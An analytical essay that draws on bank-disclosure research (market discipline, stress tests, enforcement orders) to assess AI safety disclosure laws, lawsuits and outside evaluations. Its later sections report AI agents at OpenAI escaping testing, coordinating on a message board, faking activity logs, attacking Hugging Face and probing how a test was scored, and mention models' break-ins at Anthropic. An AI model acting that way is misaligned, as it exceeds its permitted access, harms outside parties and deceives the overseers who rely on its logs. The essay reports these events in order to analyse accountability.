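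Requiring every developer to run the same tests would make comparison even easier, but tests of AI models go out of date within months, and developers would train for the ones the law named. Lehman's managers similarly worked hardest on the one ratio that investors were watching. A template that standardizes how tests are described but leaves the choice of test open avoids some of that problem, though it makes comparisons weaker. Regulators could add one or two common tests that outside evaluators run and replace regularly, so that developers don't see the questions beforehand.

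## Whether outsiders have a reason and the means to act

Someone who understands a disclosure may still do nothing, because the danger threatens other people or because they have no practical way to press the company. Crockett's conditions that outsiders have an incentive and a means to act are easier to test on banks than on AI developers, because economists can see who stood to lose money at a bank, what those people did, and whether the managers then changed course.

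### Whether investors charge banks for risk

Much of this research is about subordinated bonds, which a failed bank repays only after its depositors and other creditors. Bondholders lose money if the bank fails and gain nothing extra if a gamble pays off, so they should dislike risk about as much as a supervisor does.

Outsiders have less reason to act when they expect someone else to bear the loss. In 1984 the US government rescued Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, and a senior regulator named 11 banks that were too big to fail. A 1991 law then made rescues less likely. *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields* (Flannery and Sorescu, 1996) examines 422 bonds from 83 banking companies between 1983 and 1991. At first, the extra yield that investors demanded over government bonds had little to do with how risky a bank was. By the end, riskier banks were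 paying more. Investors had apparently been able to tell the banks apart, but had not bothered while they expected the government to pay. Flannery and Sorescu add that their evidence does not establish that investors can control banks.

The largest financial companies kept this advantage for longer. *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) studied US bonds traded from 1990 to 2012. It measured risk by a company's distance to default, roughly how far the value of its assets would have to fall before it could not pay its debts. The table shows how much a company's bond yield fell when the company became safer by one standard deviation.

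| | Mid-sized companies | Largest tenth of companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Financial companies** | 1.05 percentage points | 0.21 percentage points |
| **Other companies** | 0.56 percentage points | 0.49 percentage points |

For a bank with $20 billion of bonds, becoming riskier by the same amount would eventually cost about $210 million a year at the rate for mid-sized banks and $42 million at the rate for the largest. Size made little difference outside finance, which suggests that investors were counting on a rescue rather than on the general strength of big companies. After Lehman Brothers failed without a rescue in 2008, the yields of large financial companies became more sensitive to risk, then less sensitive again after the government's support programs.

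Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) extended the data to 2020 and no longer found a difference by size after 2012, when the post-crisis reforms were taking effect. *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations* (2017) finds that rescue expectations peaked after Lehman's failure and later returned to their earlier level, although discipline remained weaker at systemically important banks. Governments can therefore at least partly restore investors' reason to watch by convincing them that they will bear the losses.

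Depositors also respond to information when their own money is at risk. In *Bank Transparency and Deposit Flows*, Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) studied US commercial banks from 1994 to 2019. They measured a bank's transparency by how well its reported earnings and loan-loss figures predicted the loans it later wrote off. When transparency was one standard deviation higher, uninsured deposits reacted 26% more strongly to the bank's performance. If poor results led an average bank to lose $100 million of uninsured deposits, the more transparent bank would lose about $126 million.

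Managers of transparent banks replaced the depositors who left after poor results by raising interest rates to attract insured ones. As a result, total deposits were no more sensitive to performance at transparent banks than at opaque ones, although the transparent banks paid more for their funding. Deposit insurance thus weakened discipline both by giving insured depositors little reason to leave and by letting managers use them to replace the people who did.

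### Whether managers change course

*Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Bliss and Flannery, 2000) looked for investor influence on managers at 107 US banking companies between 1986 and 1997. It examined 18 actions by managers, such as cutting the dividend, issuing shares or slowing the bank's growth. An action counted as evidence of influence only if earlier movements in the bank's share or bond prices helped predict it and prices responded when the managers took it. The second condition assumes that investors who had been pressing for a change would be pleased to get it.

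Past prices helped predict 12 of the 18 actions. But share prices responded clearly to only three or four of them, and bond prices to just one, so something else may have influenced both the prices and the managers' decisions. In a looser test of only the direction of the effects, managers went against bondholders' wishes about as often as they followed them. They clearly did what shareholders wanted about twice as often as they clearly did the opposite. Bliss and Flannery concluded that supervisors would be unwise to rely on investors to limit banks' risks.

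Even strong influence from shareholders might not make a bank safer, because shareholders keep the profits from a successful gamble, while bondholders share only in the losses. Bliss and Flannery found that, after adjusting for the market as a whole, a bank's shares and bonds moved in opposite directions in 45% of quarters. Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016) found that in 2007 and 2013 markets rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest US financial institutions.

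However, Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues found in *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies* that managers adjusted their long-term targets when their bank's shares were much more volatile than those of the best similar banks, or undervalued compared with the average similar bank. Managers may care more about falling behind comparable banks than about a bad quarter.

Bliss and Flannery also acknowledge that their method can't detect a manager who turns down a risky loan because he knows investors would punish it. Nier and Baumann (2002), in *Market Discipline, Disclosure and Moral Hazard in Banking*, tried to measure this kind of caution. They studied 729 listed banks in 32 countries from 1993 to 2000 and asked whether those more exposed to discipline held more capital, after allowing for risk, size, profits and the state of the economy. The average bank's capital was about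 10.5% of its other funding.

| Difference between two otherwise similar banks | Difference in capital ratio |
|---|---|
| All deposits come from other banks, which are mostly uninsured, instead of none | +5.6 percentage points |
| Discloses every item on an index of risk information instead of none | +2.4 points |
| Has shares listed in the United States | +2.1 points |
| Has a credit rating | +0.5 points |
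| Is very likely to receive state support if it fails | −2.1 points |

An increase of one standard deviation in the disclosure index, which is more realistic than a jump from no disclosure to full disclosure, is associated with about 0.7 percentage points more capital, so a typical bank would have 11.2% instead of 10.5%. That is a useful but modest amount of extra protection. A bank that wants to raise capital by selling shares may also disclose more to attract buyers, which would make the effect of disclosure look larger than it is. Nier and Baumann used a statistical correction to reduce this problem, but no such correction is perfect.

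Banks that disclosed more held more capital only where a rescue was unlikely. Among banks that could expect state support, those that disclosed more held slightly less.

These findings are fairly consistent. A bank that expects its creditors to punish risk takes more care in advance, but once it has taken a risk, a worse price does not reliably make its managers reduce it. Both effects require creditors who stand to lose their own money. Senator Wiener's prediction that developers would not dare to publish an empty safety policy also depends on caution in advance, so the bank evidence gives it some support, provided that someone who matters to the developer would react.

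### Why shareholders want less safety than society

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $5 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose their whole investment but no more, because the law does not make them pay the company's debts. Their expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, while society's is 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion a year.

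A safeguard that removes the risk for $2 billion a year is therefore a bargain for society and a waste of money for shareholders. In general, a safeguard that costs C is worth buying for society if

C < pD

and for shareholders if

C < pV

where p is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, D is the damage and V is the value of the company. Disclosure can correct people's estimate of p, which sometimes helps. If shareholders learn that the chance is really 0.3%, their expected loss rises to $3 billion and they will want the safeguard too. But if they had the right figure all along, publishing it changes nothing. Lawsuits can't close the gap either, because a company worth $1,000 billion can't pay $5,000 billion in compensation.

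A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies might have more reason to want the safeguard. If half of the $5,000 billion in damage fell on other companies that the developer's shareholders also owned, their expected loss would rise from $1 billion to $3.5 billion, which is more than the safeguard's $2 billion cost. However, each fund owns only a small part of the developer, so it would need to persuade many other shareholders to act with it.

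Bank failures also hurt people who had no dealings with the bank, but part of the loss falls on bondholders and large depositors, who can demand higher interest if the bank looks risky or take their money out. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would have no contract with the developer and no money in it, so they could do neither.

### Shareholders and lenders

The example's $1,000 billion is realistic. Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview with the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes before Anthropic published its prospectus. Rolfes considers models going rogue a real investment risk, but an operational one that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and lost trust. He also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what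 Anthropic earns from its best models. Both pieces of advice are sensible for someone buying shares, and the second treats safety as a cost.

Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been publicly traded for years. OpenAI and Anthropic were private in October 2025, according to *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025). On 17 November 2026, Anthropic was still pressing ahead with its first public sale of shares, three weeks after it described break-ins by its models in the prospectus.

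The share price of a very large company is a poor means of punishing it for an AI incident. Even an incident that costs a $2 trillion company $10 billion should lower its share price by only 0.5%, which is less than the price often moves on an ordinary day. Investors react more visibly to growth. Anthropic reported quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months but less than many had hoped. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the company's expected value fell by about 4% on the news.

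Shareholders who dislike a developer's conduct can try to outvote its managers, but founders often have more votes than everyone else combined. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half at Alphabet. At Anthropic, Mowshowitz expects the founders to remain largely in charge indefinitely through a special Class F share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the company's public mission, but the founders and employees can overrule it together. The trust takes over only once enough founders have left, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. New shareholders will therefore have little say under either arrangement. Founders who care about safety could buy the $2 billion safeguard against shareholders' wishes, but they would not have to.

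Investors can also refuse to provide more money. This hurts a bank quickly because it constantly has to renew its borrowing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so it could do without new investors for a while. But it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times its cash, and investors will have more leverage if its revenue doesn't grow fast enough to cover the difference.

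Some of the industry's lenders have reasons not to scrutinize AI developers. Rolfes describes cloud companies lending to developers that spend the money on the lenders' services. He also says Nvidia, which makes AI chips, is backing very large debts so that OpenAI can build data centers and buy Nvidia's chips. Lenders whose loans Nvidia backs have less reason to scrutinize OpenAI, much as insured depositors have little reason to scrutinize their bank. Nvidia needs OpenAI to stay solvent, but it also sells more chips when OpenAI builds faster.

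### Business customers

A business that buys an AI model can lose money if the model makes costly mistakes, leaks its data or stops working. It can respond by changing supplier or asking for better contract terms. Both are strong ways to press developers for everyday reliability, but customers have much less reason to use them to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 are a rough test of whether customers act on disclosures. The company disclosed its models' break-ins in July, and its revenue still grew by 45% that quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth mainly to disappointing models and a strong competitor, and also mentions problems with how Anthropic's model Fable retains data. Some customers may have left over the break-ins, though total revenue can't show how many. But the reasons he gives all affect customers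 directly.

Developers can also weaken their customers' reason to watch them. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities, promises to cover a customer's legal losses, to keep selling. An indemnity is reasonable protection for the customer, but like deposit insurance, it shifts the product's risks to someone else. Customers may also find it harder to change supplier. Rolfes thinks Anthropic needs to become so embedded in its customers' work that leaving would be almost impossible.

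The most forceful action by a customer in 2026 was an attempt to make a developer less cautious. Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, after a lower court had largely sided with Anthropic, and that the company asked for another hearing. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand more protection in their contracts. The government already knew Anthropic's limits and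 wanted different ones, so better disclosure would not have led it to press for safety.

### Insurers

Insurers seem likely to support disclosure because they are paid to estimate other people's risks. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point to cyber insurance, where a company with poor security may pay a higher premium or be refused coverage. Insurers could similarly charge lower premiums to AI developers with good safeguards.

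AI failures may be hard to insure because they can hit many businesses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of making a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, costing $100 million, and the total will rarely be much higher. If all 1,000 businesses rely on the same model and make claims only when it fails for everyone, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. An insurer that charged the same premium in both cases could go bankrupt in the second.

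Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. In the earlier example, a fair premium for full cover would be $5 billion a year, so a developer that could buy it would willingly pay $2 billion for a safeguard that made the premium unnecessary. But nobody is likely to sell it $5,000 billion of cover. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These could bring in more investors, but probably only enough to cover smaller disasters.

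Insurers have been reluctant to cover even ordinary AI risks. In November 2025, several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their business policies, and standard wording for excluding generative AI became available in January 2026. Excluding a risk they can't measure is sensible, and it may make some businesses more careful with AI. But an insurer that doesn't cover a developer can't raise its premium and has no reason to inspect it. More detailed disclosures might help insurers return to the market, at least for losses they can afford.

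### Employees

A developer's staff know more about it than any other group that might put pressure on it. Many own shares, so they gain financially from fast growth, though some joined because they worry about AI and would accept a smaller payout to make it safer. Staff can object internally, refuse to do particular work, resign or report wrongdoing. At Anthropic they also share voting power with the founders.

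In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to let them support a legal challenge to the company's plan to remove its business from the control of its non-profit parent. In May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. OpenAI said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to block the change. The former employees added informed criticism but could not block the plan themselves.

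Employees' threat to resign works only if the company needs them. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If that continues, a developer may lose more of its staff without slowing down, and employees will have less leverage just as the models become more dangerous.

### Journalists, campaigners and missing system cards

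Journalists and campaigners usually have no money invested in a developer and can't withhold anything it needs. They can embarrass it, and sometimes prompt more powerful officials or customers to act. Three developers gave them an opportunity to do this in 2025 by releasing major models without a system card.

| Model | Release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | 16 April 2025 |
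| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety reporting that it had made at an international summit. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published the model card the same day. The campaign may have helped, but Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 in the meantime, so Google also knew that the law would soon require prompt publication.

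OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 did not need a card because it was not a frontier model. A month after the release, it opened a web page with safety test results for several of its models. xAI's critics included researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who could judge what was missing better than most journalists. xAI published its card six weeks after the release. By then it had also agreed to follow the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice, so it is hard to say how much the criticism mattered.

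In all three cases, outsiders pressed the companies about the documents, and none of the companies withdrew its model while people waited. A company can easily stop that kind of criticism by publishing something. Delaying a release hurts it much more, and embarrassing questions from outsiders have rarely been enough to force a delay.

Reporters do better when they find something a company has kept to itself. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A year later, Reuters' report on the German wiki led to OpenAI's disclosure scheme. Both companies changed their practices within weeks, but Meta was responding to a harm that parents could easily understand, and OpenAI to an incident that had already happened.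 Journalists would probably find it harder to get the same reaction by reporting a small chance of a future disaster.

### Disclosure under securities law

Strauss and colleagues want companies to include AI risks in the information they already owe their shareholders. In the United States, listed companies publish an annual report and must announce certain important events on a form called an 8-K, usually within four business days. Since 2023, these events have included serious cybersecurity incidents. Strauss and colleagues would add a similar category for AI incidents and a standing section on AI risks to the annual report. They also want the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, to punish misleading claims about AI and explain what companies should disclose.

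Their data show how little investors learn about AI risks from the present rules. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most were about business deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Of the 7,440 filings whose tone they could classify with a small AI model, two thirds were positive. The largest technology companies made very few of these filings; Amazon made 14 and Microsoft made 10.

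The proposal would give outsiders a way to act that the state AI laws mostly don't, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Strauss and colleagues counted 7 US class actions by investors over allegedly misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025. They also think the cybersecurity rule has worked, since companies now disclose incidents faster and in a way that is easier to compare. But the SEC was also enforcing its rules vigorously at the time, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the disclosure form.

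For catastrophic risk, the main weakness is the materiality test for what a company must disclose. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and courts weigh both the probability of an event and its size. In the earlier example, shareholders' expected loss from a catastrophe is $1 billion a year, or 0.1% of the company's value. Many investors could reasonably ignore a loss that small, even though the expected loss to everyone else is five times as large.

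Strauss and colleagues would also base the duty to report on an incident's effect on the business rather than on a model's abilities. They see this as an advantage because investors, courts and legislators already understand business losses. But the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May 2026 had no obvious effect on the company's customers or revenue, so OpenAI might not have had to report it even if it had been a listed company. The attack on Hugging Face would more likely have counted as material, but a deadline of four business days would not have led to earlier disclosure, because OpenAI published its notice the day after it discovered its link to the attack.

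The proposal also depends on which companies have to follow the rules. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the number of shareholders at which a US company must start reporting publicly from 500 to 2,000, though 500 who do not meet the SEC's wealth or income tests are still enough. Employees who receive shares as pay do not count, and an investment vehicle with many members can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the members separately, narrow the exemption for employees, and require a company to register once it had privately raised, for example, $1 billion or had 250 shareholders. All the leading developers would easily pass the $1 billion limit, so they would have to report to investors even if they did not want to sell shares to the public. Had this rule been in place, Anthropic's risk factors would have become public years earlier.

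## What official checking and enforcement add

Unlike bondholders and AI customers, bank supervisors can inspect a bank's internal records, question its staff and order it to change. They usually keep their findings confidential, but governments have sometimes published them, and economists have studied whether outsiders learn more from these findings than from the banks' own reports.

### What investors learned from the 2009 stress test

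In early 2009, investors suspected that several large US banks were insolvent and did not trust the banks' own figures. Federal agencies responded with a stress test, which estimated how much each bank would lose if the recession was worse than forecasters expected. More than 150 examiners, analysts and economists applied the same assumptions about unemployment, house prices and growth to the 19 largest banking companies. They estimated that these companies would lose about $600 billion over two years in that scenario. On 7 May they published each company's estimated losses and the amount of new capital it had to raise. Ten companies were short of capital by about $75 billion in total, including $33.9 billion at Bank of America.

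Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, used changes in banks' share prices, adjusted for movements in the whole market, to find out how much of the stress test results was news to investors. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Shares in banks with larger shortfalls than investors expected did worse when the results came out. Peristiani and colleagues think the test helped calm the panic by giving investors information they badly wanted.

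This fits Crockett's view that markets are better at ranking institutions than at judging how much risk there is. Readers of system cards may have the same limitation, so an official examiner could help most by telling them how large a developer's shortfall is.

The government had also promised that any bank unable to raise its missing capital within six months could get it from the US Treasury. Examiners could therefore publish a bad result without causing the bank to collapse. Only one of the ten banks, the car-loan company GMAC, needed new government money. The promise probably calmed investors too, and a study of share prices can't fully separate its effect from the effect of the published results.

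### The European test that passed Irish banks

European supervisors published the results of a similar test of 91 banks in July 2010. Only seven failed, and their combined shortfall was €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland asked the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a rescue, largely because of its banks' losses, and in December the state took over Allied Irish Banks.

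The test was lenient where investors were most worried. It counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading but not on those they planned to keep until maturity, although several governments were in financial trouble. National supervisors also did much of the testing of their own banks. They had a reason to find those banks healthy, because a supervisor that failed a large bank would have had to ask its own government for the rescue money, and Ireland's government had almost none left.

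Ireland tested its banks again in March 2011, and an outside firm, BlackRock, estimated their loan losses. By then the rescue program had set aside up to €35 billion for banks. The test found a shortfall almost seven times as large as the one a Europe-wide test had found eight months earlier.

| | United States, May 2009 | Europe, July 2010 | Ireland, March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banks tested** | 19 | 91 | 4 |
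| **Banks short of capital** | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| **Total shortfall** | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €24 billion |
| **Who would pay if investors refused** | US Treasury | Each bank's own government | Irish state, with rescue loans |

Most of the banks in the European test published their holdings of each country's government bonds, so analysts could apply their own, harsher assumptions. Publishing the data behind a test result gives outsiders some protection against a lenient examiner.

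### When banks published their supervisors' demands

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and gives each one an extra capital requirement to cover risks that the standard rules miss. Banks that worry the ECB get a higher requirement, so it works rather like an official grade. Until January 2020, only 69% of these banks published theirs, either voluntarily or because EU market-abuse rules required it. The ECB then began publishing the figures, and EU law made disclosure compulsory in 2021.

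Beyer and Dautovic (2025), in *Bank Transparency and Market Efficiency*, compared the banks that published their requirement with those that kept it secret. They measured a bank's funding cost by dividing its yearly interest payments by everything it owed, and adjusted for differences such as size, loan quality and conditions in each country. On average, the banks that published had funding costs 11.5% lower. But the two groups' costs may already have been diverging for other reasons. When Beyer and Dautovic allowed for each bank's own trend, the average saving was only 6.1% in the ECB version of their study.

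Their most striking estimate covers only the safest quarter of the banks that published their extra requirement, those with one below 1.5% of risk-weighted assets. These banks paid 31.1% less than banks that kept their requirement secret. The estimate allows for each bank's trend, and without that adjustment it would be 54%.

The secretive banks paid about 1.31% a year on average, which comes to €654 million a year for a bank that owes €50 billion. Cutting that by 31.1% would save the bank about €203 million a year, and cutting it by 6.1% would save about €40 million.

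In the main version of the study, the riskiest banks paid more for funding if they published their official grade. Among banks that did not publish, the riskier ones tended to pay less than the safer ones, so secrecy had been protecting the riskier banks. This is good evidence that investors use a published official grade. It is weaker evidence on compulsory disclosure, because the data stop in early 2020, before the law applied to every bank. In a stricter calculation that also accounted for each bank's funding cost in the previous quarter, the average bank did not clearly benefit from publishing. Beyer and Dautovic also studied only funding costs, not whether riskier banks then became safer.

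### Publishing enforcement orders

Publication can also change how supervisors behave. From 1989, US law required bank regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders, which instruct a bank to correct unsafe practices. In *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) found that regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner after the change. Uninsured depositors also withdrew money from the banks named in the orders, especially where there was news coverage, and troubled banks failed faster.

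Faster failure is not necessarily bad, since a weak bank that stays open can lose more of other people's money. But the study also found that regulators began to rely more on warning signs the public could see. A regulator that worries about public criticism may pay less attention to dangers that only its own examiners can find.

Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, supervisors had seen many of its problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. At the time of the failure, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The findings were confidential, so depositors had only the bank's published accounts to go on, and nobody outside could ask the supervisors why they were waiting. Publishing the findings in 2022 might have started the run earlier, but it might also have made the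 bank raise capital while it still could.

### New Zealand's signed statements

New Zealand tried relying mostly on disclosure. From 1996, banks had to publish a detailed statement every quarter. Every director had to sign it, confirming that the bank had adequate systems for controlling its main risks and was using them properly. Directors could face criminal penalties and personal liability if a statement was false or misleading. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which supervises the banks, did little inspection of its own. For most of this period the country had no permanent deposit insurance, so depositors had a strong reason to read the statements.

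Officials believed that signing made directors take risk more seriously. That is plausible, but New Zealand's good record with banks doesn't prove it, because Australian supervisors were watching the Australian banks that own the country's four largest banks.

The statements were long and hard to compare, and ordinary depositors made little use of them. In 2018 the Reserve Bank replaced some of them with an online dashboard that shows the banks' main figures side by side. The IMF had recommended in 2017 that New Zealand rely less on directors' assurances and supervise banks more directly.

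A 2019 case supported the IMF's criticism. The Reserve Bank announced that ANZ, the country's largest bank, had stopped using its approved model for calculating one type of capital it had to hold in December 2014. ANZ's directors kept signing statements that the bank complied with its conditions. The Reserve Bank raised that capital requirement by about 60%, to NZ$760 million. The directors may well have believed what they signed, but a personal signature does little good if nobody tests the claim. A 2023 law gave the Reserve Bank stronger powers, including on-site inspection.

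Official verdicts on banks have helped investors most when the examiners had seen the records, had no reason to hide bad news, and gave every bank a figure on the same scale. The verdicts also helped more when weak banks had a source of money to fix their problems. In AI, the nearest equivalent to that money is a way to make a dangerous project safe without closing the company, such as the power to hold back a model until its safeguards work.

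### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Its claims rest on two laws that are much older and more general than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public-nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, and California argues that OpenAI's unsafe tests put anyone with an internet connection at risk.

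Disclosure matters most to the fraud claim. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state further claims that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

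No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that it is strengthening its safeguards and transparency, according to AiSeek's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events* (2026). In August it had promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It also said then that the July incident had not affected customer data or its services.

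If the state wins, it will have used published promises the way supporters of disclosure hoped. A customer who noticed that OpenAI wasn't following its framework could only complain or leave, but the attorney general can demand documents and ask a court to order changes. The case could also lead other developers to promise less.

SB 53 seems to have played little part so far. The complaint's title page cites only the two older laws, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because California's unfair-competition law lets it treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. But an SB 53 claim might be harder to win than the fraud claim. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, applies to models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, so OpenAI could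 argue that the framework did not cover an experimental model in a test. The fraud claim avoids that argument because it applies to misleading statements wherever OpenAI made them.

The older law may also be more expensive to break. Its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but courts can count a very large number of violations. In a case about pelvic implants, California's courts counted misleading marketing materials as separate violations and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million. California is also asking for OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged violations.

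No penalty under SB 53 had been announced by early December 2026, when the law had been in force for only eleven months. In August, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. The lack of fines could mean that developers are obeying the law. But the state has no routine way to check, so the public can't tell whether developers are obeying the law or the state isn't enforcing it.

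### The 80 incidents and the 27

California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but admitted to the attorney general's office that there had been more than 80 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, outsiders still knew about roughly a third of them four months after the attack.

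The two figures may not be comparable. OpenAI may have used a broader definition when it answered investigators than when it chose what to publish, and some of the unpublished cases may have been trivial. California has not published a list, so outsiders can't check. There is no similar figure for Anthropic, Google or Meta, so outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI's 80 losses of control are many or few for a developer of its size. The 2009 stress test was useful partly because examiners put the same questions to all 19 banks, whereas California has investigated one company after a well-known incident.

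Under legal pressure, OpenAI gave California's investigation a figure that journalists, customers and the company's own disclosure scheme had not brought out. The attorney general served a subpoena on 30 September, but California alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, a developer can delay a formal investigation for weeks by handing over documents that anyone could already read. Bank supervisors do not have to depend on subpoenas, because their examiners have routine access to banks' records.

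On 3 August, 15 states led by Iowa demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The states thought OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. General laws like these give many officials a reason to investigate, even in states with no AI disclosure law.

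### The investigation that OpenAI invited

A company can also voluntarily give outside researchers access. After the July attack, OpenAI did this for two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Their report came out in late August, about two and a half months before California sued.

Besides the faked activity logs, the investigators found that around 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than simply stealing the answers. This correction to the early accounts matters because a developer that only hid its answer keys better would not have removed that motive. California now uses both figures in its lawsuit, so a voluntary investigation has helped an official one.

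OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. They looked only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had left the first message on 12 May, so the review excluded more than six weeks in which OpenAI might have stopped the problem. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

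The resulting report explained the agents' actions well but the company's poorly. Outsiders needed both, because investors, customers and legislators can press managers who ignored a warning but can't discipline an agent. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the report but noted that it hardly discussed OpenAI's organizational failures. The investigators may have had to accept the restriction to get access, since nobody could force OpenAI to let them in. Their work is therefore good evidence that independent experts can understand these incidents quickly, but not that developers will invite them to ask the most embarrassing questions.

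### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced the first four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators' announcements and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe the main terms.

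| Evaluator | What it will examine | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The first phase covers only that training run |
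| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo and METR have much more access to OpenAI than outsiders usually get. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can also tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. In September, OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

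Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits of a six-week pilot that begins in early December 2026. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any extra access Transluce requests, though Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. Its full findings will go to a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

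The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. If Transluce discovered that an internal model like July's prototype was deceptive, the board committee would know but the public would not. The committee could still act to prevent harm, but the finding would not help outsiders discipline the company.

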